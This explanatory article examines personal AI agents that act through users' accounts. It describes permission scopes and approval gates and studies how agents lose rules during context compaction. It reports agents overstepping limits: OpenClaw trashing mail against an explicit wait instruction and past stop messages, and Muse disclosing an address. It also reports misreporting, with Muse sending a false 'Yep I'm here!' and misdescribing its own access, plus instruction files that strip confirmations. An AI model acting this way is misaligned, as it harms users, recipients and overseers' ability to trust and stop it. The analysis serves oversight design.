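# AI agents that send messages from a person's accounts: notification, approval and oversight after the fact

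## How an agent acts through a person's accounts, and when the person finds out

A personal AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person through that person's accounts. It can read an inbox, add events to a calendar, fill in forms on websites and write to other people. An agent works out the steps towards a goal and then takes them in outside services, as Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, whereas a chatbot replies within a conversation. To prepare a business trip, for example, an agent could check the flight confirmations in the person's email, look for gaps in the calendar, research transport and draw up a schedule, all from one instruction.

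Most of those steps affect only the *user*, the person whose accounts the agent works through. A message also affects its *recipient*, who has usually agreed to nothing. Users can change or stop a message if they hear of it before it is sent, but afterwards they can only deal with the consequences. The same product may notify the user before or after sending, depending on a setting the user chose weeks earlier.

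### The products in December 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the US and Canada in September 2026 and in the UK in late November. The Week's *Muse* reports 11 million downloads in the first two countries. Most people pay nothing for it. The app requests access to email and calendar and, to work at full capacity, to the address book, bank account and credit card. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a person can install the app and never connect an account.

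OpenAI's agents, called dots, run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI released them in September to subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 opened them to the $20 plan and to Europe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, writes that they can send emails and make purchases, depending on what the user gives them access to. ChatGPT as a whole has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying ones, according to company figures in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These figures are only an upper limit on the number of people who use dots.

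Google renamed its Gemini Spark agent Tasks in November and made it free in the United States, according to Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026). UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, which summarizes a report in The Verge, also lists Canada, Japan, Korea, Australia and India. In October, The Indian Express described Anthropic's Claude Duet as a research preview with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the US. The same article mentions Instinct, a startup that has its own personal agent and raised $1 billion in its latest funding round. Grok Bot, which can answer email, costs $30 a month, according to Blaze Media's *What exactly are AI agents, and how much can you trust them?* None of these figures measures how many people let an agent write from their email account.

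People with some technical skill can also run an agent on their own computer or server, and choose the model and the software around it. A user who does this is an *operator*.

### Tools, tokens and scopes

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an inbox by itself. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, connects it to the mail provider. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. A tool for sending mail requires an address, a subject and a body. When the model's output contains a request for that tool with those inputs, the harness passes the request to the mail provider and returns the provider's response to the model as text. The model then produces its next request, and so on until the task ends.

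Every action therefore goes through the harness, which can refuse or hold it whatever the model has produced. An *approval gate* holds a message until the user allows it.

The mail provider needs evidence that the user agreed to give the program access. Google and many other providers use a standard called OAuth 2.0. The user presses "connect", signs in on the provider's own page and sees a list of what the program is asking for. If the user accepts, the provider issues an access token, a long string of characters that the harness attaches to its later requests. The password stays with the provider. The program can usually renew the token without asking the user again, so one acceptance may last until the user disconnects the account. To connect Apple's iCloud Mail to ChatGPT, the user instead enters an app-specific password, according to OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. An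 account linked in either way is a *connected account*.

Each line on the consent page corresponds to a scope, which is a named kind of access. Google's published list of Gmail scopes includes one for viewing messages and settings, which lets a program read the whole mailbox but not send anything. Another lets a program "Send email on your behalf", and a broader one covers reading, composing and sending. The scope for drafts also allows sending ("Manage drafts and send emails"), and the list has no scope for drafts alone. A user who wants an agent to leave drafts in Gmail but never send them therefore has to rely on the harness to block sending.

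Google also sorts the scopes by sensitivity. Permission to read mail is in the strictest class, and developers who store such data on servers must go through a security assessment. Permission to send mail without reading it is one class lower. The class definitions cover access to the user's data, but not the effects a message might have on its recipient.

The agent's own settings add a second layer of control on top of the provider's scopes. ChatGPT's options for connected apps run from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts. According to OpenAI's help page, these options change when ChatGPT asks before using the access it already has, but not what an app can reach. Under the strictest option, the agent can still send messages but stops to ask first. "Allow all actions" is a *standing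 permission*, consent that the user gives once and that covers later actions of the same kind. OpenAI warns that this option carries elevated risk, since actions may run without further confirmation.

Standing permission matters more when the agent works while nobody is watching. Google's agent keeps working in the cloud when the user's device is off, and Claude Duet can check its user's accounts every few hours. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced tasks that run once, repeat on a schedule or a trigger, or monitor for changes. A new Gmail message can be the trigger, so a stranger can start a run in the middle of the night by emailing the user. The task pauses for the user's review if the next action needs approval, but it may continue without review if a standing permission covers the action.

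### Who gets the message, and whose name is on it

Some of an agent's messages go only to its user. These include answers, requests for approval, reports of finished work and *unsolicited notifications*, which the user did not request at that moment. Dots, for instance, flags changes in email and calendars that the user may have missed. Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, a review, complains of "a slew of hopeful notifications" about emails that would otherwise have gone unread or been deleted. A needless notification takes only a moment's attention, but requests for approval reach the user in much the same way, and someone used to dismissing notifications may also dismiss an important request.

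A message to another person in the user's name is far more consequential. When the harness sends an email with the user's token, the provider treats it as the user's own mail. The email carries the user's name and address and passes checks for forged senders, because it did come from that account. It can continue a thread the user began years ago. A copy goes to the Sent folder, and replies come to the user's inbox, where the agent may read them first. Any trace of the program is in technical headers that mail programs normally hide. Unless the text mentions an agent, the recipient has no ordinary way to tell that one was involved, and will take the wording, promises and tone to be the user's.

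Agents can also write or speak to others under their own name. Google's agent telephones shops and garages in the US to ask about stock and prices or to make appointments, and according to GSMinfo's *Google зробила свого ШІ-агента Gemini Tasks безкоштовним* it introduces itself as an AI. OpenAI's Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) connects with managing schedules and reading forwarded mail. The recipient then knows what sent the message and can ask to hear from the person instead. But mail from the agent's own address leaves no copy in the user's Sent folder, and the replies don't go to the user's inbox. Unless the company copies the user in, the user can end up knowing less about the exchange than if the agent had used their account, even though the arrangement is more honest towards the recipient.

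### Levels of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for these differences long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles, and how much of that work a computer might take over. Their report contained a scale of ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers the person every option, then a few, then a single suggestion, and the person still does the acting. An agent that leaves a draft for its user to send is at level 4. From there on the computer acts:

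- **Level 5:** it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** it gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- **Level 7:** it acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
- **Level 8:** it acts, and informs the person only if asked.
- **Level 9:** it acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
- **Level 10:** it decides everything and ignores the person.

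The 2000 paper also separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different level for each. This suits personal agents well, because an agent may go through an entire inbox unprompted but still wait for approval before it replies to anyone.

Suppose a landlord writes to a user at 9:00 on a Monday, offering to renew the lease at a higher rent and asking for a quick answer. By 9:02 the agent has written an acceptance. The user is in a meeting until 10:30 and won't check messages before then. The landlord reads email at 9:30.

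| Level | What the agent does | When the user finds out | Until when the user can stop the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, acts only if approved | Shows the draft at 9:02 and waits | 10:30, with the email unsent | Until the user approves it, however late |
| 6, acts unless vetoed | Gives notice at 9:02 that it will send at 9:12 | 10:30, with the email sent | 9:12 |
| 7, acts and then informs | Sends at 9:02 and reports at once | 10:30 | 9:02, before any notice |
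| 8, informs only if asked | Sends at 9:02 | 18:00, on asking what the agent did that day | 9:02, before any notice |
| 9, informs if it chooses to | Sends at 9:02 and classes the reply as routine | Thursday, when the new lease arrives | 9:02, before any notice |

Levels 5 and 6 both give the user a say in advance, but they treat silence differently. At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, silence counts as a refusal for the time being, so the landlord waits while the user is busy, asleep or out of signal. At level 6, management by exception, silence counts as agreement, so the veto helps only a user who sees the notice in time. Ten minutes were not enough in this example. A two-hour window would have been, but it would also have delayed every harmless reply by two hours. When level 5 requests are frequent, people start to approve them without looking, a decline in attention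 known as *approval fatigue*.

From level 7 upwards the user cannot prevent the action, and the levels differ in how much the user can repair. At 10:30 the user can ring the landlord and awkwardly withdraw the acceptance, an hour after the landlord read it. If the meeting had ended at 9:05, a correction might have reached the landlord together with the mistake. By Thursday the landlord may have turned another tenant away. A prompt *after-the-fact report*, meaning any notice, summary or log from which the user learns of an action already taken, can therefore limit the damage a good deal, but it comes too late for the user to decide whether the agent should act.

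The scale also assumes that the report is true. In a language-model agent, the same model that took the action often writes the report, and it can leave things out or get them wrong. An *action log* is more reliable because the harness or the account provider writes it. The most familiar example is the Sent folder. OpenAI similarly advises users to check the provider's own result or receipt for a financial transaction, because a message from ChatGPT does not establish that the transaction went through. But a log that the user has to open is level 8 in practice. The activity view that OpenAI is adding to dots lets users follow current tasks and stop them, which helps those who look at it while the task is still running.

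Products rarely sit at one level. In ChatGPT the user confirms every payment that a dot makes, which is level 5, but the settings for other actions can be much looser. Those settings control only whether the agent asks beforehand, and none of the four options for connected apps determines whether the user will be at level 7, 8 or 9 afterwards. The level can also change without the user touching a setting. OpenAI updated dots in December and, in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), described them as "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". Whether the user sees the next message in advance then depends on how the agent interprets an earlier approval.

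How firmly a level holds depends on what enforces it. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from those that exist only because an instruction asks for them. They studied "skills", which are instruction files that people share and copy, and that an agent loads when they match its task. A line in a skill can remove a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction, but it can at most steer the agent around one that the harness enforces, for instance by telling it to run a command with an option that skips the approval prompt.

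Sanko and Tian estimate that about one in seventeen of 1.53 million English-language skills contains a line that loosens human control. Among the loosening lines in their hand-labelled sample, 27.4% removed a confirmation, which moves the agent from level 5 to level 7 or beyond. Another 4.5% reduced what the agent tells its user, which moves it towards level 9. About 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally. The one-in-seventeen figure is rough, since in a test the classifier behind it missed about two in five loosening lines, and about three in ten of the lines it flagged were not loosening lines. The files also come from public code repositories, and many of the examples concern programming, so the rate among people's email assistants could be quite different. Even so, a user who believes that their email assistant always asks for confirmation may have installed a file containing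 an instruction to skip that step.

### Taking a message back

Email has no reliable way to retrieve a sent message. The sender's provider gives a copy to the recipient's provider, and the protocol that carries mail between them has no command for getting it back. Some workplace systems offer a recall, which works mainly when both people use the same system, and several chat services let a sender delete a message from both ends of a conversation. Neither helps once the recipient has read, forwarded or acted on the message.

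The "undo send" button in many mail programs works only during a short wait, usually well under a minute, before the program hands the message over. It cancels the message during that wait but cannot retrieve it afterwards. On the scale, this is level 6 with a very short veto period. The button helps a person who notices a wrong name just after pressing "send", but it is of little use to someone who does not know that a message is leaving. It is also part of the mail program's own window, so when a harness sends through Gmail's programming interface, the message goes out at once without an option to undo.

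Other actions in the same accounts are easier to undo. Gmail's scope for reading, composing and sending mail does not let a program bypass the trash and delete messages permanently. Only one scope allows that, and Google advises developers to request it only if they really need it. A deleted message can therefore stay in the trash until the user notices. Google's scopes provide no similar safeguard for outgoing messages.

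The maker of an agent could build a queue that holds every outgoing message for half an hour and shows it to the user. Nylas, a company that sells email connections to developers, offers a scheduled send that queues a message and sends it later under the ordinary Gmail permission. The landlord would get an answer at 9:32 instead of 9:02, and a user whose meeting ended at 9:30 would have two minutes to read it before it was sent.

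## Meta's Muse: permissions that allowed more than users understood

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. By that night a stranger had his home address and had come to collect a keyboard while Robb was out. About a week earlier, Muse had given Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., a suggestion that drew on text messages he believed it could not read. Robb later concluded he had given permission without realising it. Meta says Aten did the same, which Aten denies.

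### How Muse decides whether to ask

In *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement of September 8, Meta promised that the agent would check with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel enforces this. Sentinel runs on the same cloud machine as Muse but separately, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel allows it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says that Muse cannot override Sentinel. The harness therefore enforces the approval requirement, which does not depend on the model following an instruction.

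Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action. A standing permission presumably works by creating such a policy, which would explain why the user sees no further prompt. Meta's executives told Axios that they were wary of approval fatigue, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. But the risk of a message depends on who receives it. Sending a home address to a stranger, for example, is much riskier than sending it to a courier.

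Sheasha, a vice president in Meta's AI division, wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that Reuters saw internal posts in which employees were still reporting serious flaws in launch week. According to one post, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos after someone asked it to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party.

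### The keyboard sale

Robb first told the story on Threads. Muse had accepted a low offer for his keyboard, 15 Canadian dollars according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, and had given the buyer Robb's address for pickup. The buyer drove for half an hour. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not at home. The buyer waited, left angry and gave Robb a negative rating.

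Muse told Robb only then. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the message, which began "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup" and in which Muse admitted that the automatic reply had said Robb was at home when the agent could not verify it. The report was fairly candid but badly timed. The buyer still had to drive there after the deal was made, so a notice at that point would have given Robb time to cancel the visit, though it could not have undone the disclosure of his address.

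Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. His posts spread widely, and David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, became involved. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Robb then corrected his account. When he first asked Muse to handle the listing, it had drafted a message template that included the pickup address. He chose "allow always" over "allow one time", expecting Muse to check with him before giving out the address. Instead it sent the template to "everyone that gave me an offer". An Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), traces the disclosure to "always allow" permissions that Robb granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, where he had entered the address. Both accounts could be true if Muse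 copied the address from the profile into the template.

The correction withdraws only the claim that Muse gave out the address without permission. Robb told the Associated Press that he had also expected Muse to check before accepting an offer, and neither report establishes whether his "allow always" covered agreeing to a price. The reply about being at home was false regardless of what he had allowed. With another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error and made no further comment.

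Nearly all of this comes from Robb and his screenshots. His correction is more credible than the first version in one respect, because it makes him look careless and undermines a story that had gone viral. But he made it after hearing from the company, which had an interest in that explanation.

### What "allow always" covered

When users consent to an agent's message, they agree to a type of action, the recipients, the content and the duration of the permission. With "allow one time", they can decide all four together, because there is one message to one person and it is about to be sent. "Allow always" extends the duration and, less obviously, can also widen the types of action, recipients and content. When Robb made his choice, he could not have known who would make offers, so he was accepting recipients he could not yet judge.

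The template's wording is fixed, so Robb could in principle have read all of it beforehand, but its effect depends on when it is sent. Giving the pickup address is a normal part of a sale once Robb has accepted a price, but sending it in reply to any offer reveals where he lives to people he hasn't yet decided to deal with. The automatic "Yep I'm here!" has the same weakness. It is true on some evenings and false on others, so a user who approves the wording in advance cannot be sure it will be true each time it is sent.

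It can be just as unclear which types of action a permission covers. Giving an address, accepting a price and confirming that someone is at home are different actions, even though each is a short reply in the same Marketplace chat. Engadget reports the two options but not the rest of the prompt, so it is hard to tell how many of these actions the permission specified.

Robb could have made a sensible choice on every screen and still ended up sharing his address with strangers. A seller needs a pickup address in his profile. A buyer who has agreed a price needs that address, so it belongs in the template. And someone who hands over his listings to avoid haggling has good reason to choose "allow always". Each permission was valid, but together they meant that anyone who offered any sum for a keyboard would learn where Robb lived. Nothing in his description of what happened suggests that a screen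 stated this explicitly.

In Meta's defense, "always" has a plain meaning, and Robb chose it over an option that would have given him what he wanted. An agent that kept asking after being told not to would also be a poor product. But Meta had advertised an agent that checks before sensitive actions, and a user who knew that could reasonably assume it would check before giving out a home address, whatever the setting.

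A narrower permission might have helped. Axios reported at launch that users could limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Limiting it to one transaction would at least have kept the agent from sending the address to other people making offers. But Robb seems to have wanted the agent to send the address only after Robb had accepted the price, and a limit to one period or service does not express that condition.

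### Muse's settings in November

Meta described the settings again in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user can choose whether Muse may act without asking, and for how long. Each approval covers only what the user agreed to, and the user can withdraw it at any time. Muse also keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do, and every permission the user has approved.

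Much of this was in place at launch, including time limits, the record of actions and the choice between letting Muse read email and letting it send email. The clearest change in wording is the flat rule on purchases, which would not have helped Robb because he was selling. The November page doesn't mention him or any change made because of his case. It also doesn't set an every-time rule for home addresses. Going by the page's description, a seller could still give Muse a standing permission to reply to buyers and get the same result.

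The page could also lead a reader to expect what Robb did. Near the top, it says that before Muse does "anything like sending an email or buying something" it will show the user exactly what it is about to do and wait. Further down, it says that users can relax this for everything except purchases. It also says that Muse connects automatically to Facebook, Instagram and Threads if the user's accounts are in the same Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings page. This is convenient, but a Marketplace seller who had to connect Facebook manually might have stopped to think about what the agent would find there. Robb has largely disconnected Muse from his apps, though he told the Associated Press that he would consider using it again.

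### Jason Aten's text messages

Aten had installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini that he keeps for testing such programs. On September 19, according to the timeline in Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, Muse sent him an unsolicited notification with an idea for a column. The idea came from a conversation about the new iPhones he was having in Apple's Messages app with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. The notification also flagged a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. In his column, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten wrote that he remembered explicitly refusing access to his messages.

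Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse replied that the Mac app could see incoming notifications and had passed their contents to the phone, and that it had no access to his chat history. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten looked further and found that Muse had been syncing the Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462. The row number marks a position in the database and doesn't show how many messages were copied, but reading a few notifications would hardly have produced it.

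Singleton replied that message syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten must have switched it on. On September 30 Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that syncing requires the user to turn on Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that gives a program access to nearly all the files on the machine, and to enable a Messages connector inside Muse. Aten answered that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list of programs for that setting. He also argued that if he had unknowingly clicked on something, that would still be really bad, because people should not be surprised by what a system can read.

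Independent developers mostly sided with Meta on the technical point. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, reports that he added test code to his own Mac program to read the database, and that macOS blocked it. When he tried going through another program that had access, the Mac displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, concludes that Muse probably asked Aten to turn the setting on, and that he either forgot turning it on or did not understand it.

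Tsai, who develops Mac software, also explains why such a mistake is easy to make. A program cannot request Full Disk Access through a standard macOS dialog, so it shows its own instructions and sends the user to the system settings. The setting is all or nothing, so someone who wants an agent to search their mail also exposes their messages and browsing history, and cannot see afterwards what the program read.

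So Full Disk Access was probably on at some point, despite what Aten saw in the list. It is less clear whether he took the second step, enabling the Messages connector. Reece tested Apple's barrier, but the connector is Meta's own software, and only Meta's word supports the claim that it stays off until the user enables it. Aten could have turned on the Mac setting during installation and still refused the connector. In that case his memory of refusing would be correct and the fault would lie with Meta, which denies any unauthorised access. A dated entry in the record of permissions that Meta describes would do much to settle the question. The two sides still disagree about whether Aten took either step.

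They agree that Muse's explanation was wrong. According to Centrum.cz, Singleton conceded that the agent had misdescribed its access and that notifications were not the source. On its November page, Meta nevertheless advises users to ask Muse what it can access.

Apple announced on October 2 that it would require "very explicit user action" before a program gets Full Disk Access. Tsai doubts that a stronger warning will help much. People install Muse because they want it to find things in their mail or messages, and they would still have to share everything or do without.

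### The people on the other end

Even if Aten did opt in, Robles and the editor did not. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it. The buyer of Robb's keyboard hadn't agreed to anything either, and he spent an hour on the road because of an acceptance Robb didn't know about.

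People lose control of a letter once they post it, and most accept that the recipient may show it to a spouse or have an assistant file it. But a person usually decides to show a particular letter to a particular reader, while an agent may go through years of correspondence because its user flipped one switch, perhaps without thinking about the correspondents at all. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto pointed out in the same report that withdrawing access later does not undo this, because the agent has already taken in the data.

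Meta does offer some protection. Its November page states that it does not link information about people who don't use Muse to any Meta account, or store it in a way that lets the company reasonably identify whose it is. It also does not train its models on interactions that contain private messages. These limits apply to the company, and the agent can still use the data for the user. The launch announcement gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions when it sends out dinner invitations. The same ability could lead Muse to mention a friend's illness in a message to someone else. The user can tell Muse to forget a person, but Meta's page describes no way for that person to request it.

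Choosing a more private app may not protect a sender. On November 18 Reuters reported tests, done with help from staff at the messaging service Signal and from the AI Now Institute, in which Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages on Android phones. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), a summary of that report, explains that Muse got the text through its permission to see notifications, and nobody had to connect Signal to it. Muse had wrongly told Aten that it used this same route on a Mac. The phone had already decrypted the text to display it, so the tests do not show that Muse broke Signal's encryption. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and repeated that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

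The phone's owner can set Signal to leave message text out of notifications, but people who message the owner cannot change that setting and would not ordinarily know that an agent was reading their messages.

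## OpenClaw and the deleted inbox: an approval rule kept only in the conversation

About six months before Meta released Muse, Summer Yue, a safety researcher and director of alignment in Meta's AI division, lost control of a different agent. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source program, on a Mac mini. On February 23, 2026, she posted on X that the agent had been "speedrun deleting" her inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the post had close to 10 million views by early March, when speakers debated it on the main stage at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

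### From a test inbox to a real one

Yue had used the same routine for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, with the agent suggesting what to clear out and waiting for her answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she pointed it at her personal inbox. "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete," she wrote, "don't action until I tell you to."

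Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, show the agent's commands appearing in the chat on her phone as they ran. A comment in one command read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming, and she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process the agent was using.

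She then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it answered, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails without her approval. It apologised, told her "It won't happen again," and said a new rule was already in a file called MEMORY.md.

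Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and the figure of "hundreds" comes from the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the incident as her report and cites one news story. PC Gamer wondered whether the episode was real. But Yue had little reason to invent it, since it embarrassed her professionally and she called it a "rookie mistake". Some retellings exaggerate the loss. A speaker in Barcelona said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, although the command spared recent mail and the list of messages to keep. Trashed mail can also usually be recovered for a while, unlike a sent message.

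### Why the stop messages failed

Yue learned of the deletions while they were happening, sooner than Matt Robb learned of his keyboard sale. This helped her little, because she could not stop the run from where she was.

OpenClaw had a stop command. People replied to Yue on X that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and PC Gamer noticed that she had never sent the word on its own. The harness compared each incoming message with a short list of phrases and ended the run if the whole message matched. Any other message went to the model as ordinary text, and its effect depended on when the model received it and what the model did next. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that before the incident the list consisted of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". "Stop don't do anything" did not match because of the words after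 "stop".

Strict matching makes sense because a user who writes "stop archiving the school newsletters" wants to change the job, not end it. But people in a hurry write what they would shout at a person, and few will have memorised a list of six words.

A day or two later OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and other variants as stop phrases, ignored trailing exclamation marks, and recognised stop words in several more languages. OpenClaw's current help page also lists "stop don't do anything", so each of Yue's three messages would now end a run. Another user may still type a phrase that isn't on the list. A stop button would avoid this problem if the harness handles it directly.

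Killing the processes worked because it left no program to send the model's requests to the mail provider, but Yue had to be near the machine to do it. Someone farther away would have had to use the mail account's security page to revoke the agent's access, which takes longer but works even if the agent's software doesn't respond.

### How compaction can remove a rule

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction is a routine way of keeping a long conversation going.

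A language model does not retain a conversation between steps, so the harness sends it the conversation again at each step: the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results of its tools. This must all fit in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Each email an agent reads becomes part of the conversation. Several hundred real emails can fill the window, even though a few dozen in a toy inbox may never do so.

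OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a help page newer than the incident, describes what happens as the limit approaches. The harness uses a model to summarize the older part of the conversation, then replaces those messages with the summary and leaves the most recent ones unchanged. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model now works from the shortened version. Routine compaction happens silently unless the user has turned on notices.

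Yue gave her instruction before the agent started on the inbox, so hundreds of emails may have come after it in the conversation, which would have put it in the part that the summary replaced. The agent had also been archiving mail in other accounts with her permission. A summary that described the job as clearing old mail from several accounts would have been mostly accurate, but a model could have continued from it with no sign that one inbox was to be treated differently.

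Yue did not treat her diagnosis as complete. She had earlier gone through the agent's instruction files and deleted every "be proactive" line she could find. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. The agent's "Yes, I remember" does not show whether it had retained the rule, since her question had just repeated it. The best evidence would be the summary, which OpenClaw saves with the session, but the screenshots show only the chat and the commands.

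### Tests of the explanation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on what Yue reported. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The inbox exceeded the context limit they had set, which triggered compaction partway through. They prepared 20 such conversations and continued each with five different prompts, such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

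The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule. Losing the rule therefore made deletion far more likely, though most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but not that it is correct. It also used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 that is much weaker than today's leading models.

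Stronger models also lose rules, but at very different rates. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents a long task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a dropped rule rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

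The same paper examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover many requirements from the files it has already produced, but an instruction like "wait until I tell you", the kind Yue gave, may exist only in the conversation.

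### The first deletion, with and without a gate

Suppose compaction has removed the approval rule, and the model then outputs a command to move a batch of emails to the trash. If the rule existed only in the conversation, the harness has nothing to check the command against, so it runs the command and the emails leave the inbox. Yue finds out when the command appears on her phone.

The harness would have done the same a few minutes earlier, while the rule was still in the conversation. Until then, the inbox was safe only because the model had not produced such a command. Yue's weeks of success therefore showed that the model followed the rule in short conversations, but not what would happen after compaction, which a small inbox presumably never caused.

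If the rule is stored in the harness, the harness identifies the command as a deletion, pauses it and requests Yue's approval. The summary does not affect the rule, because the rule was never part of the conversation. Yue sees the request at 6:00, before the command has run.

OpenClaw's release notes from that week show that it already had approval gates for commands. An operator could list programs that could run without approval and have the harness ask before running any others. It is unclear how Yue had set this up, and such a gate might not have prevented the deletions. The agent searched her mail with a command-line program called gog and apparently used the same program to trash it. If she had put gog on the list so that the agent could search, the deletions could also have gone through. A useful gate would have needed separate rules for reading and deleting, and for this inbox and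 the accounts where she had already agreed to archiving.

Read-only permission from the mail provider would have been a simpler safeguard for this job, because the agent only had to read the inbox and make suggestions. The provider would then have refused every attempt to trash a message, whatever the model or the harness did.

Rules in text are still useful because they can express conditions that no settings page offers. Robb, for example, wanted his address given out only after he had accepted a price. Developers can also make such rules last longer. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each lasting instruction into a separate list, which they attached to every new summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions, compared with 17% on average for ordinary compaction. But preserving a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When they repeated the rule to the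 inbox agent right after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step.

### What the promise was worth

"It won't happen again" is a prediction that the model had no way to make true. The conversation did not retrain the model, so any improvement has to come from the new line in MEMORY.md, which Yue could check by opening the file.

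That line is better than an instruction in the chat because the file stays on disk after compaction and after the conversation ends. But whether the model sees the rule at the right moment depends on how the harness loads the file. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) placed the same rules in different parts of an agent's context and then compacted it. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, the block of standing instructions that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry that was compacted with the rest. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so these increases are probably larger than they would be in everyday use, but they suggest that a memory file helps mainly when the harness adds it again after each summary.

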